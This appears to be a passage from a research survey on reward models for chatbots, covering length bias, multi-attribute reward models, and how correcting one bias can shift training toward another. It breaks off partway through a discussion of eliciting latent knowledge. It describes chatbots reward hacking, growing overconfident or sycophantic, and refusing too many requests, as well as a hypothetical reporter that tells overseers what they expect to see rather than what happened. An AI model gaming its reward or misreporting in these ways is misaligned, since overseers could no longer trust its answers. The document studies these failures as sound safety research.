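The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt would not change the loss. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that a response scoring 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response scoring 2 on another.

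A preference label records which response won but not why. If the winners tend to be both correct and long, rewarding either feature lowers the loss, so a single score mixes the two. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary reward model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations ranked by people. Raters preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The model predicted their choice 70.1% of the time, only slightly better than always picking the longer response. Its accuracy was 86.8% when raters preferred the longer response, but only 39.3% when they preferred the shorter one.

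In an invented example, a reward model rates correctness and verbosity from 0 to 4, then adds them with weights of 0.5 and 0.4:

| | Correctness | Verbosity | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1 |
| Response B | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 + 1.4 = 2.4 |
| B minus A | −1.0 | +2.0 | −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3 |

The totals show only that B wins narrowly. The attribute scores show that length decided the result, because B loses 0.5 points on correctness and gains 0.8 on verbosity. A would win with any verbosity weight below 0.25. As in reward decomposition, the parts explain the total because they add up to it, so the fourth premise of the argument for extra targets holds by design. But the explanation depends on accurate attribute scores. If the "correctness" score partly measures length, the table understates how much length mattered.

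### Five ratings for each response

Training such a reward model requires ratings for each attribute. Wang, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia collected them for 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team and its contractor discarded about half of the ratings to improve quality.

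The reward model has one output for each attribute, and training lowers the squared errors:

L_attr = Σ_k (r̂_k − r_k)²

Here r_k is the raters' score for attribute k and r̂_k is the model's prediction. This method is called attribute regression. Because the ratings have a fixed scale, developers can compare predicted scores across prompts.

When training a chatbot, the researchers combined the predictions into one reward: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They gave no weight to complexity or verbosity. They chose the weights that best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench, a set of response pairs for testing reward models.

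Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that predicting verbosity explicitly helps the model distinguish it from quality. That is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the verbosity output. Verbosity and helpfulness also had a correlation of only 0.06 in their data, compared with 0.26 in an earlier version of the dataset, so using length would have done little to help the model predict helpfulness.

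### Weights that depend on the prompt

A fixed set of weights does not suit every prompt. Safety matters more when a user asks about something dangerous than when they ask for help with algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore built ArmoRM, which predicts 19 attributes and uses a small second network to choose their weights for each prompt:

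R = Σ_k g_k(prompt) × r′_k

The weights g_k are zero or more and add up to 1. The second network learns them from pairs of responses, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

Most of the attribute scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so any such weighting would have rewarded length. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute:

r′_k = r_k − λ_k × r_verbosity

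They chose each λ_k so that the adjusted score had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The score could still correlate with verbosity on responses unlike those in that dataset.

ArmoRM uses the frozen encoder of an existing Bradley–Terry reward model, so its 19 attribute heads are linear probes. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the original model. The frozen representation must therefore have held useful information that the original head did not use well. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from naming attributes, because ArmoRM's heads and weights also learned from additional data.

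Single scores are still the norm. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one number as the typical output of a conventional reward model, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as the usual formulation. Researchers now mostly study ArmoRM, which scores several attributes, for comparison. *reward-lens* (2026) measured how far through a network a preference between two responses takes shape. This happened about 90% of the way through Skywork, a single-score model, but earlier in ArmoRM, where it also varied more between pairs. The paper attributes the difference to ArmoRM's multiple attributes. But ArmoRM's encoder was frozen, so the attributes could not have changed it, and the difference may come partly from the two models using different encoders.

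### A head for length that developers throw away

ODIN has one head for quality and one for length, and discards the length head after training. During training, the total score is the sum of the two, r_Q + r_L, and the Bradley–Terry loss applies to that sum. Two further losses separate the heads:

L_length = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

L_orthogonal = |w_Q · w_L|

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of training responses, and w_Q and w_L are the weights of the quality and length heads. The first loss pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards 0 and the length head's towards 1. The second pushes w_Q and w_L towards being orthogonal. A quality head with weights of zero would satisfy both losses, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights.

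The length head can account for the part of the raters' preference that length explains. After training, only the quality head supplies the reward. Its correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy on the test pairs was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary model.

| Reward model | Correct when raters preferred the longer response | Correct when raters preferred the shorter response |
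|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the orthogonality loss | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

These figures suggest that ODIN removed less of the length bias than the correlation implies. Given that raters preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs, the ordinary model picked it in about 78% and ODIN's quality head in about 73%. The quality head still chose the longer response more often than people did, possibly because the length loss compares responses across a batch, and most of those answer different prompts. A head's scores can be uncorrelated with length across the batch even if the head favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

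ODIN improved the chatbots trained on its scores. Chen and colleagues trained many versions of Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, and had GPT-4 judge their answers. Because GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, they compared chatbots with similar average answer lengths. ODIN's best chatbots scored higher than those trained without it at every average length of 210 tokens (word fragments) or more, even though the researchers had spent more effort tuning the chatbots without ODIN and had tried penalising length directly. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's chatbots at each of three matched lengths, although each comparison covered only 60 prompts.

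### Training both kinds of score together

The Bradley–Terry loss can use large collections of cheap comparisons, while attribute regression needs detailed ratings but learns more from each response. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added comparisons to the HelpSteer2 ratings so that researchers could test both methods on matched data, and then combined them. In July 2025, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, proposed SMORM, which trains one encoder on both losses at once:

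L = L_BT + L_attr

One head gives a preference score and the other scores the five HelpSteer2 attributes. Unlike in ArmoRM, both losses change the encoder. The two heads' training datasets do not have to contain the same responses.

The researchers tested whether SMORM prevents reward hacking on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. They used Gemma 2B, a small language model, as both the chatbot and the starting point for each reward model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the new kind of prompt supplied a "gold" score as a stand-in for human judgement. They optimised the chatbot's answers either by reinforcement learning or by generating up to 405 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. If the reward rises while the gold score falls, the chatbot is probably exploiting the reward model.

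With ODIN as the reward model, the gold score rose slightly when the researchers selected among answers but fell during reinforcement learning, so controlling for length alone was not enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines a further problem, that blocking one bias may push training towards another.

Averaging the scores of two separate models, one trained on preferences and one on attributes, worked better than ODIN in both tests. But the pair did worse than the preference model alone at selecting among answers, because the attribute model was weak and made the average less accurate. SMORM did best in both tests. Using only its preference head worked about as well as averaging both heads, so developers could train with the attributes and then ignore the attribute scores.

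The reinforcement learning behind these results left out a common safeguard against reward hacking, a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. When the researchers built the reward models from Mistral 7B, a larger model, even the ordinary reward model showed no clear sign of hacking on new prompts, although SMORM still did better.

### What the SMORM theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score:

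average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

The constant c is larger when attribute ratings rise more strongly with the preference score, and ε accounts for the parts of the attribute scores that the preference score does not capture. The proof assumes that the sum of the attributes correlates positively with preference, which is reasonable if raters prefer more correct and more helpful responses.

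The guarantee is only a lower bound on the attribute average, so a response with a higher preference score can still have a lower average. If c = 0.5 and ε = 1, a preference score of 4 guarantees an average of at least 1, and a score of 6 guarantees at least 2. The response scoring 4 could still average 3 while the response scoring 6 averages 2. The average can also rise while correctness falls, if verbosity rises enough. And the assumption would hold if raters preferred long responses and rated them higher on every attribute, in which case a model that measured length could satisfy the theorem.

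The theorem also does not explain why joint training helps. Its proof treats the encoder as given, so it would apply equally to two heads fitted to a frozen encoder.

### Insight or regularisation?

SMORM's attributes might help by training the encoder to distinguish a good response from one that is merely long. Or they might act as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting quirks of its training data but doesn't identify them.

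A second theorem in the paper supports a statistical explanation. The attribute ratings provide more information about the encoder's parameters, so training estimates them with less random error. The lab results may have helped the pneumonia networks in the same way. But the proof assumes that systematic error is close to zero, and a preference for length in the raters' choices is a systematic error that more precise training would reproduce more closely.

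A rival method, GRM, provides a rough test because it regularises the encoder without attribute ratings, by also training it to generate text. The table gives average RewardBench scores, using the best of four GRM variants in each row.

| Starting model and number of preference pairs | Ordinary | Best GRM | SMORM preference head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.5 | 72.8 |
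| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 76.4 | 77.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.5 | 79.8 |

GRM achieved 72% to 91% of SMORM's gain, so most of the improvement on this benchmark did not require attribute ratings. However, picking the best variant favours GRM, and SMORM had a larger advantage when the researchers trained chatbots. GPT-4o preferred the SMORM chatbot's answer to the GRM chatbot's in 69.5% of comparisons with the smaller training set and 65.7% with the larger one. The ratings probably add something beyond regularisation, but the experiments do not show how much of that benefit depends on having separate attributes. Caruana's test of shuffling the extra labels would help determine this, as would replacing the five ratings with five copies of one overall rating.

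The clearest evidence of insight comes from using the attribute heads to monitor training. Zhang and colleagues used them to score a chatbot's answers while it trained on the ordinary reward model. Complexity and verbosity rose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. The attribute scores identified what had changed, whereas the gold score indicated only that something had gone wrong. When the chatbot trained on SMORM's preference head instead, all five attributes rose. This result is less independent because the attribute heads share an encoder with the preference head, but the gold score also rose.

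### When ratings move together

An attribute score can be informative only if its ratings differ from those for the other attributes. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points on the five-level scale. Heads trained on these two ratings will therefore learn almost the same function, much as separate heads for the coin and the end of the level would in CoinRun.

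This also makes the weights hard to interpret. Nvidia's reward weights helpfulness at 0.65 and correctness at 0.8. Ignoring coherence, moving all 1.45 to correctness would give a score that correlates at 0.99 with the original. A developer therefore can't conclude much from a claim that a response won on correctness and not helpfulness.

Correctness and helpfulness ratings may be correlated because a wrong answer is rarely helpful. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that the correlation was higher than in their earlier dataset because almost all the responses were coherent, so they differed mainly in factual errors. But raters might also let an overall impression influence every rating. To tell these explanations apart, developers need responses that are good on one attribute and bad on the other, such as an accurate answer to the wrong question. Such an answer should score high on correctness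 and lower on helpfulness.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on style with RM-Bench, which includes pairs of responses that share a style but differ in a key fact, so their complexity scores should be almost equal. In a model trained only on HelpSteer2's attributes, the difference in complexity scores within a pair had a variance of 1.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness. The average difference in complexity was small, so this was mostly noise, but in any one pair it could outweigh the difference in quality. With joint training, the variance was 0.11 for complexity and 0.62 for helpfulness.

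### When an AI supplies the ratings

Human ratings are expensive, so many datasets use a language model as the rater. UltraFeedback contains about 240,000 responses rated by GPT models. Zhang and colleagues argue that quality matters more than quantity. Their evidence is that an attribute model built from Gemma 2B scored 55.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2's 20,000 human-rated responses, compared with 50.6 after training on UltraFeedback. But their Mistral 7B model scored 66.0 with HelpSteer2 and 76.3 with UltraFeedback, so the AI ratings were useful to the larger model.

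Accuracy on a benchmark does not show that the attributes are separate, though. An AI rater that is biased toward long answers may give them higher marks for honesty, helpfulness and correctness alike, so five ratings from the same model are not independent checks. Tools such as *BiasScope* (2026) look for these biases in the rater. BiasScope alters answers in ways known to mislead AI raters, collects the rater's explanations of its mistakes, and has a second model use those explanations to propose further biases.

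*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that disagreement between raters can reveal a spurious feature that nobody has named. Suppose one rater is swayed by length and another by confident wording, but both care about accuracy. Accuracy is the only feature that affects both raters' scores, so a reward model can learn to keep it and discard the rest. The proof assumes that every rater responds to all the genuine qualities and that no spurious feature sways every rater, since such a feature would look the same as a genuine quality in the ratings.

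With a single AI rater, there are no other raters to compare it with, so every feature it responds to counts as shared by all raters. Several AI raters would help only if their biases differed. Human raters can also share a bias, so a dataset with many of them may have the same problem.

### Finding biases that nobody named

ODIN can separate length from quality because someone suspected a length bias, but reward models have many other biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that the models still favoured length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers also found less familiar biases involving the styles of particular language models and the order of answers.

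Some researchers search the preference data for such features. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to describe seven datasets without choosing hypotheses in advance, and found that a small number of readable features accounted for most of the preferences. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, and rediscovered length, formatting and the wording of refusals. It also found that a teacherly opening line predicted the label in the maths questions better than correctness did. These searches show what a reward model could learn from the data, but a particular model may not have learned it.

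Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for biases in the reward model directly. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, they had a language model propose biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often gave higher scores to responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. The five HelpSteer2 heads might have revealed the made-up content through a low correctness score, but none of them measures spacing.

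A reward model can also build its score from features that are interpreted later. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o describes each feature from the texts that activate it. One feature responded to ethical considerations such as privacy, and another to calculations and programming. The features contribute directly to the score, but the reliability of their names depends on GPT-4o's descriptions.

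He and colleagues test each explanation by changing the responses. Their explainer, a language model, reads two responses and describes a behaviour that might account for the higher score. Another model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall. Like moving the coin in CoinRun, this tests the main output directly.

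Both scores moved as predicted for 38% to 48% of the open-ended explanations, depending on the models involved, compared with 19% to 23% for an earlier method that chose from a fixed list of attributes. For most of the open-ended explanations, at least one score did not move as predicted.

The researchers used 50 pairs of responses to identify six behaviours that could raise a reward without improving the answer. These included padding, repeating the user's details, and adding precise-looking ranges of uncertainty. They then added the behaviours to rejected responses and retrained three reward models on the results. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, one model's score rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining it on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2%. Across the three models, ordinary data produced 60% to 71% of the gain, so targeting the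 six behaviours accounted for less than half of it.

These methods relax the third premise because nobody has to name the variable before the search, but someone still has to decide whether each discovery is a fault. For example, a range of uncertainty is valuable if the evidence supports it but misleading if the chatbot invented it, and the reward model might score the answer equally highly in either case.

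## When correcting one bias moves the pressure to another

Suppose developers find that a reward model favours long answers, and they correct the bias. They have named and measured the variable, as the third premise of the argument for extra targets requires. The correction can remove the length bias from their test data and still produce a worse chatbot, because length is correlated with other features, such as how confident an answer sounds. Once the reward for length is gone, training can change those features too. *Reward Bias Substitution* names this problem and studies it with proofs, a training experiment and a review of published corrections.

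### Subtracting a feature from the reward

To correct a bias, developers first need to measure it. The paper uses linear reliance, the set of coefficients that best fits the reward model's scores as a weighted sum of features:

score ≈ g_1 φ_1 + g_2 φ_2 + … + g_K φ_K

Here φ_k is the value of feature k for a response, such as its length, and g_k is the reliance on that feature. The coefficients come from ordinary least squares:

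g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦR]

Φ is the list of features and R is the score. The averages run over the audit distribution, the fixed set of responses on which developers check the reward model. The simplest correction subtracts one feature's contribution:

R′ = R − g_1 φ_1

If the reliance on length is 0.5 points per 100 words, the correction subtracts 2 points from a 400-word response. Fitting the formula again to the corrected scores gives a length coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. A check for length bias on the same responses is therefore guaranteed to pass, because the developers have already subtracted what it measures. ODIN corrects for length in a more elaborate way, by discarding a length head.

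Training rewards the chatbot for answers it writes itself, which form the policy-induced distribution. These differ from the audit responses, so a correction that is right for the audit can be wrong in training. Suppose a reward model gives one point per 100 words up to 200 words and nothing for further length. If every audit response is shorter than 200 words, the correction subtracts one point per 100 words. A chatbot that writes 400 words then loses 2 points for the last 200 words, which earned nothing in the first place. The paper cites evidence that real reward models' scores level off as responses get longer.

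### Length and confidence

A correction can have side effects even if the coefficient is right for every response. Developers usually train a chatbot to raise its average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, known as the reference policy. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under this objective is:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

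Any feature that is common among high-reward responses becomes more common, whether or not it earned the reward.

In an invented example, each response has a length, a stated confidence and a quality, measured in standard deviations from the original chatbot's average. The reward model adds them with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 1. The original chatbot hedges more in its longer answers, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.4. Longer answers are also somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.3 between length and quality. Confidence and quality are unrelated. If the features follow a normal distribution and β = 1, training shifts each average by the sum of the reward weights, each multiplied by its feature's correlation with the feature in question:

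| Average after training | Original reward | Length removed from reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.68 | 0.18 | −0.50 |
| Confidence | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Quality | 1.15 | 1.00 | −0.15 |

The original reward for length had held confidence down because longer answers contained more hedging, so removing that reward let confidence rise. In general, removing it changes confidence by −ρa / β, where a is the weight on length and ρ is the correlation between length and confidence. Confidence rises only if ρ is negative. If longer answers sounded more confident, the same correction would reduce both biases.

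The reward model's weight on confidence does not appear in this formula. It was 0.3 before and after the correction, and confidence would have risen by 0.20 even if the weight had been zero. "Moving the pressure" therefore describes this example only loosely, since the correction removes an opposing force.

Both of the example's assumptions about confidence have some support. Language models can write longer answers when unsure, because they hedge and elaborate. Reward models have also given higher scores to answers that stated higher confidence but were otherwise identical.

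### Training with a length penalty

The researchers tested for this effect by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, against a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At each setting, they trained four chatbots for 600 steps, each with a different random seed.

They then tested the chatbots on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

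| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| AUC of confidence as a predictor of correct answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended. At λ = 8, the chatbots also became more confident, less accurate on TriviaQA, and worse at telling their correct answers from their mistakes. Training without the penalty left these measures almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The changes at λ = 4 were mostly too small to be sure of. Even at λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy ran from 29% to 52%. A test with 1,000 questions would give a much narrower interval for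 a single chatbot, so the four seeds must have produced quite different results.

The experiment shows a loss of accuracy more clearly than a shift of pressure onto confidence. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while confidence rose by 4, so the gap between them grew mostly because accuracy fell. The researchers did not test whether the reward for sounding confident caused either change. They propose testing this by measuring how the reward model's scores vary with confidence across the trained chatbot's answers to the same prompt, with length held equal.

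A length penalty doesn't always have the same side effect, either. The paper cites a 2025 experiment by Miao and colleagues, who applied a similar penalty to three other chatbots. The answers still got worse late in training, but the remaining problem was that the chatbots were too cautious and refused too many requests.

### Six possible outcomes

The paper classifies a correction by comparing a chatbot trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The classification depends on whether true quality changes and whether the average of any other unwanted feature changes.

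| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The researchers treat TriviaQA accuracy as true quality and stated confidence as an unwanted feature, so the result at λ = 8 is a harmful substitution. If they had not measured confidence, it would have looked like overcorrection.

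The labels don't reflect the direction of the change. A correction that made a chatbot's answers shorter and less overconfident would still count as substitution or contaminated success. In the paper's simulation of harmful substitution, the second unwanted feature falls. Developers should therefore look at the measurements as well as the label.

Overcorrection can happen because the developers subtracted too much, or because length carried real information, as it does when a question needs a detailed answer. To find out which, the paper recommends subtracting different fractions of the feature's contribution. If one of them works better than the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, removing the feature probably removes something useful. In the invented example, removing a fraction c of the reward for length lowers quality by 0.15c, so no partial correction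 helps.

### Why an audit cannot identify the outcome

The paper proves that no test on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. The proof relies on three premises:

1. The test uses only a fixed set of responses and the information attached to them, which may include the original scores, the corrected scores, every feature and even the true quality.
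2. Those responses do not come from the chatbot that developers are about to train.
3. Training finds the best policy under the penalised objective.

The first premise covers ranking accuracy, correlations with length, and the overall scores of benchmarks such as RewardBench. It favors the test, because no real benchmark records the true quality of every response.

The proof then uses four chatbots that developers might train with the same reward model and the same correction. In the audit responses, length, confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The reward model gives each of the three a weight of 1, and the correction removes length. The chatbots differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their own responses. The table uses β = 1 and reverses the sign of the paper's correlation between length and confidence, so confidence rises where it would have fallen.

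| Chatbot | Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any test that satisfies the first premise has the same inputs for all four chatbots, so it gives the same result for each. If that result is a success, it is correct for A and wrong for the other three. Adding features or response pairs to the audit would not help, because they would not show how length varies with quality in the chatbot's own answers.

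The second premise matters most in practice. If the audit responses come from the chatbot itself, developers can estimate what training will do by weighting each response by exp(reward / β). This works poorly for responses the chatbot rarely produces. An audit of 1,000 responses will probably contain no examples of a type of answer that originally appears once in 10,000, even if training goes on to make it common.

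Real training only approximates the third premise, but this is a minor weakness. The argument needs the four chatbots to respond differently to the same correction, which does not require an exact optimum.

The theorem shows that an audit can mislead, but not how often. The paper cites a study by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised chatbots against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of that optimisation when the reward model selected among finished answers, and 0.61 when the chatbot was trained with reinforcement learning. Although these reward models differed in general accuracy rather than in bias corrections, the result suggests that audits are informative but not decisive.

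### Measuring the trained chatbot

In the paper's matching positive result, developers can identify the outcome if they measure true quality and every unwanted feature in the responses of both trained chatbots. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those measurements define the outcomes. The result is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure and on which responses.

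The researchers retested two published length corrections on five reward models to see whether the choice of responses matters for them. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt, as a simple substitute for training. One correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. It cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all the answers to a set of general instructions.

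But a reward model choosing an answer compares responses to the same prompt, and across such responses the average strength of the correlation with length rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For one small Skywork model the correlation went from 0.09 to −0.23, so a mild bias towards long answers became a stronger bias towards short ones. On school maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the same correction, and the bias was stronger than before in the four newer ones. One of them chose the right answer 71.5% of the time before the correction and 67.9% after it. ODIN's length loss has a similar weakness.

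The second correction, by Fein and colleagues, estimates the length bias from long and short answers to the same prompt. On the general instructions, it weakened the correlation between length and reward within prompts for all five reward models. An AI judge that adjusts for length preferred the corrected choices for four of the five, by at most 54.4% to 45.6%. Some of the researchers who ran the retest also developed this correction, so an independent comparison would be useful. The retest measured no unwanted feature other than length, so it can show whether the correction failed to reduce length bias, but not whether another bias replaced it.

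The paper then reviews 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models or in training on preferences. None reports enough evidence to establish a success:

- Five show quality falling in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the retest.
- Twelve show an improvement after training or selection but do not measure a full set of other unwanted features. ODIN is among them.
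- Thirteen do not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the resulting chatbot.

This finding shows only that evidence is missing, so many of the corrections may have worked. A few of the works tracked length or refusals, but none measured confidence in the trained chatbot's answers. The SMORM experiments, which the review does not cover, came closer by tracking five attributes and a quality score, but they did not track confidence or sycophancy.

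### Whac-a-mole in image classifiers

In 2023, Li and colleagues had already reported a similar effect in computer vision. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* showed that training an image classifier to ignore one shortcut could make it rely more on another. One of the paper's datasets, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts, the background and a second object that appears with the car. Methods that corrected for the labelled shortcut made the classifier rely more on the unlabelled one. Correcting for a single named shortcut, as in the method Makar and colleagues tested on X-rays, could have the same effect.

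Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out when this happens in a simple linear classifier. Each feature has a strength, which counts in favour of the right answer when the feature agrees with the label and against it when the feature disagrees. The classifier is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the car itself has a strength of 3 and always agrees with the label, the background has a strength of 2, and the object has a strength of 4:

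| Background | Object | No correction | Background corrected | Object corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Without a correction, the classifier gets the images in the second row right because the background and the car together outweigh the misleading object. Correcting the background bias removes the background's support, so the classifier gets those images wrong. The background bias had been offsetting the bias from the misleading object, as with length and confidence.

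Correcting the object instead makes all four rows right, even though the background remains a shortcut. In this model, developers can correct the strongest shortcuts until the sound feature outweighs the rest, without having to find every one. In Alavi's simulations with a linear classifier, the theory predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy.

In the model, accuracy on the worst-served group never falls as developers correct more shortcuts. In the table, the lowest total rises from −3 to −1 or 1. But this guarantee assumes that a correction changes only the shortcut. If developers edit training images to vary the background and accidentally alter the car, the classifier may learn to rely less on the car. There is no such guarantee for reward models, because a chatbot's longer answers can also be better. In the invented length example, removing the reward for length made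 the answers worse on average.

### Features missing from the list

The positive result for reward models still requires a list of unwanted features. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* raises the same objection to shortcut corrections in general, noting that tests of them mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts and do not show whether it uses meaningful features instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* acknowledges this limit and recommends that developers claim only "no substitution within the measured panel".

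A good measure of quality reduces the problem. If quality falls, developers know that the correction has done harm, even if they never measured the feature responsible. They would still mistake harmful substitution for overcorrection, or contaminated success for success, if they failed to measure the relevant feature. But any measure of quality is also a proxy. If the researchers had tested the length penalty only on MMLU, they would have seen no harm.

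Averages can also hide changes. If a chatbot became more confident on questions it got wrong and less confident on questions it got right, its average confidence might stay the same.

Automated searches can suggest features for the list but may miss important ones. When Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched the Skywork model used in the length-penalty experiment, 10 of their 17 candidate features raised the reward even though an AI judge disfavored them. Their search did not measure stated confidence, the feature that later moved.

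The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, because these tend to vary together. Eight language models gave 14,375 responses to people describing conflicts in which they were at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length might therefore encourage sycophancy. The training experiment showed no detectable increase, but it instead measured how often a chatbot changed its answer when the user questioned it. The chatbot already did this 72% of the time before training.

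The paper also gives developers the following advice:

- Use the corrected reward model to select answers or train a chatbot briefly, then measure quality and the listed features in the results.
- Repeat the test with at least two chatbots of different origins, since the proof shows that the same correction can help one and harm another.
- Have a judge that is independent of the reward model assess quality.
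- Check the correlation with length among answers to the same prompt, as well as across the whole dataset.
- Report how widely the scores vary before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on training as doubling β, so the chatbot moves less from where it started.

The length-penalty experiment itself used only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

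## Can an extra output be trusted to report on the main one?

No list of unwanted features is ever complete, so developers might prefer to add an output that answers questions about what the model did, such as "Did you fake this test result?" But they have to train that output too, usually on answers that people supply or approve. Those answers are a proxy for the truth, so the extra output can have the same fault as the main one.

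### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this argument with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes a video of the room and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people, with the diamond still on its pedestal. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

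To predict that video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the theft and the picture somewhere in its encoder. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second head, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers train it on simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

At least two reporters would fit the simple cases. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

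| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no theft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simple, obvious theft | No | No | No |
| Complicated, hidden theft | No | No | Yes |

The argument has four premises:

1. The predictor represents what really happened, including events the camera does not show.
2. The training answers come from people and cover only cases that people understand.
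3. In those cases, people's beliefs are correct.
4. Nothing else in training favours the direct translator.

If all four hold, the two reporters have the same training error, as the coin and end-of-level heads do in CoinRun, so developers cannot tell from that error which one they have. Freezing the encoder and fitting the reporter as a probe would not help, because the labels would be the same.

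If the third premise fails, the problem gets worse. Suppose a camera trick misleads the labellers in 10 of 1,000 training cases. The direct translator disagrees with those 10 labels and the human simulator disagrees with none, so training favours the simulator. Random labelling errors would not have this effect, since neither reporter could predict them.

Training may produce the human simulator, but Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. They want a method that works however the predictor reasons, because they fear that methods tested on weaker systems could fail suddenly on stronger ones. So one plausible counterexample is enough for them to reject a proposal, even one that would usually work.

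### Proposals and counterexamples

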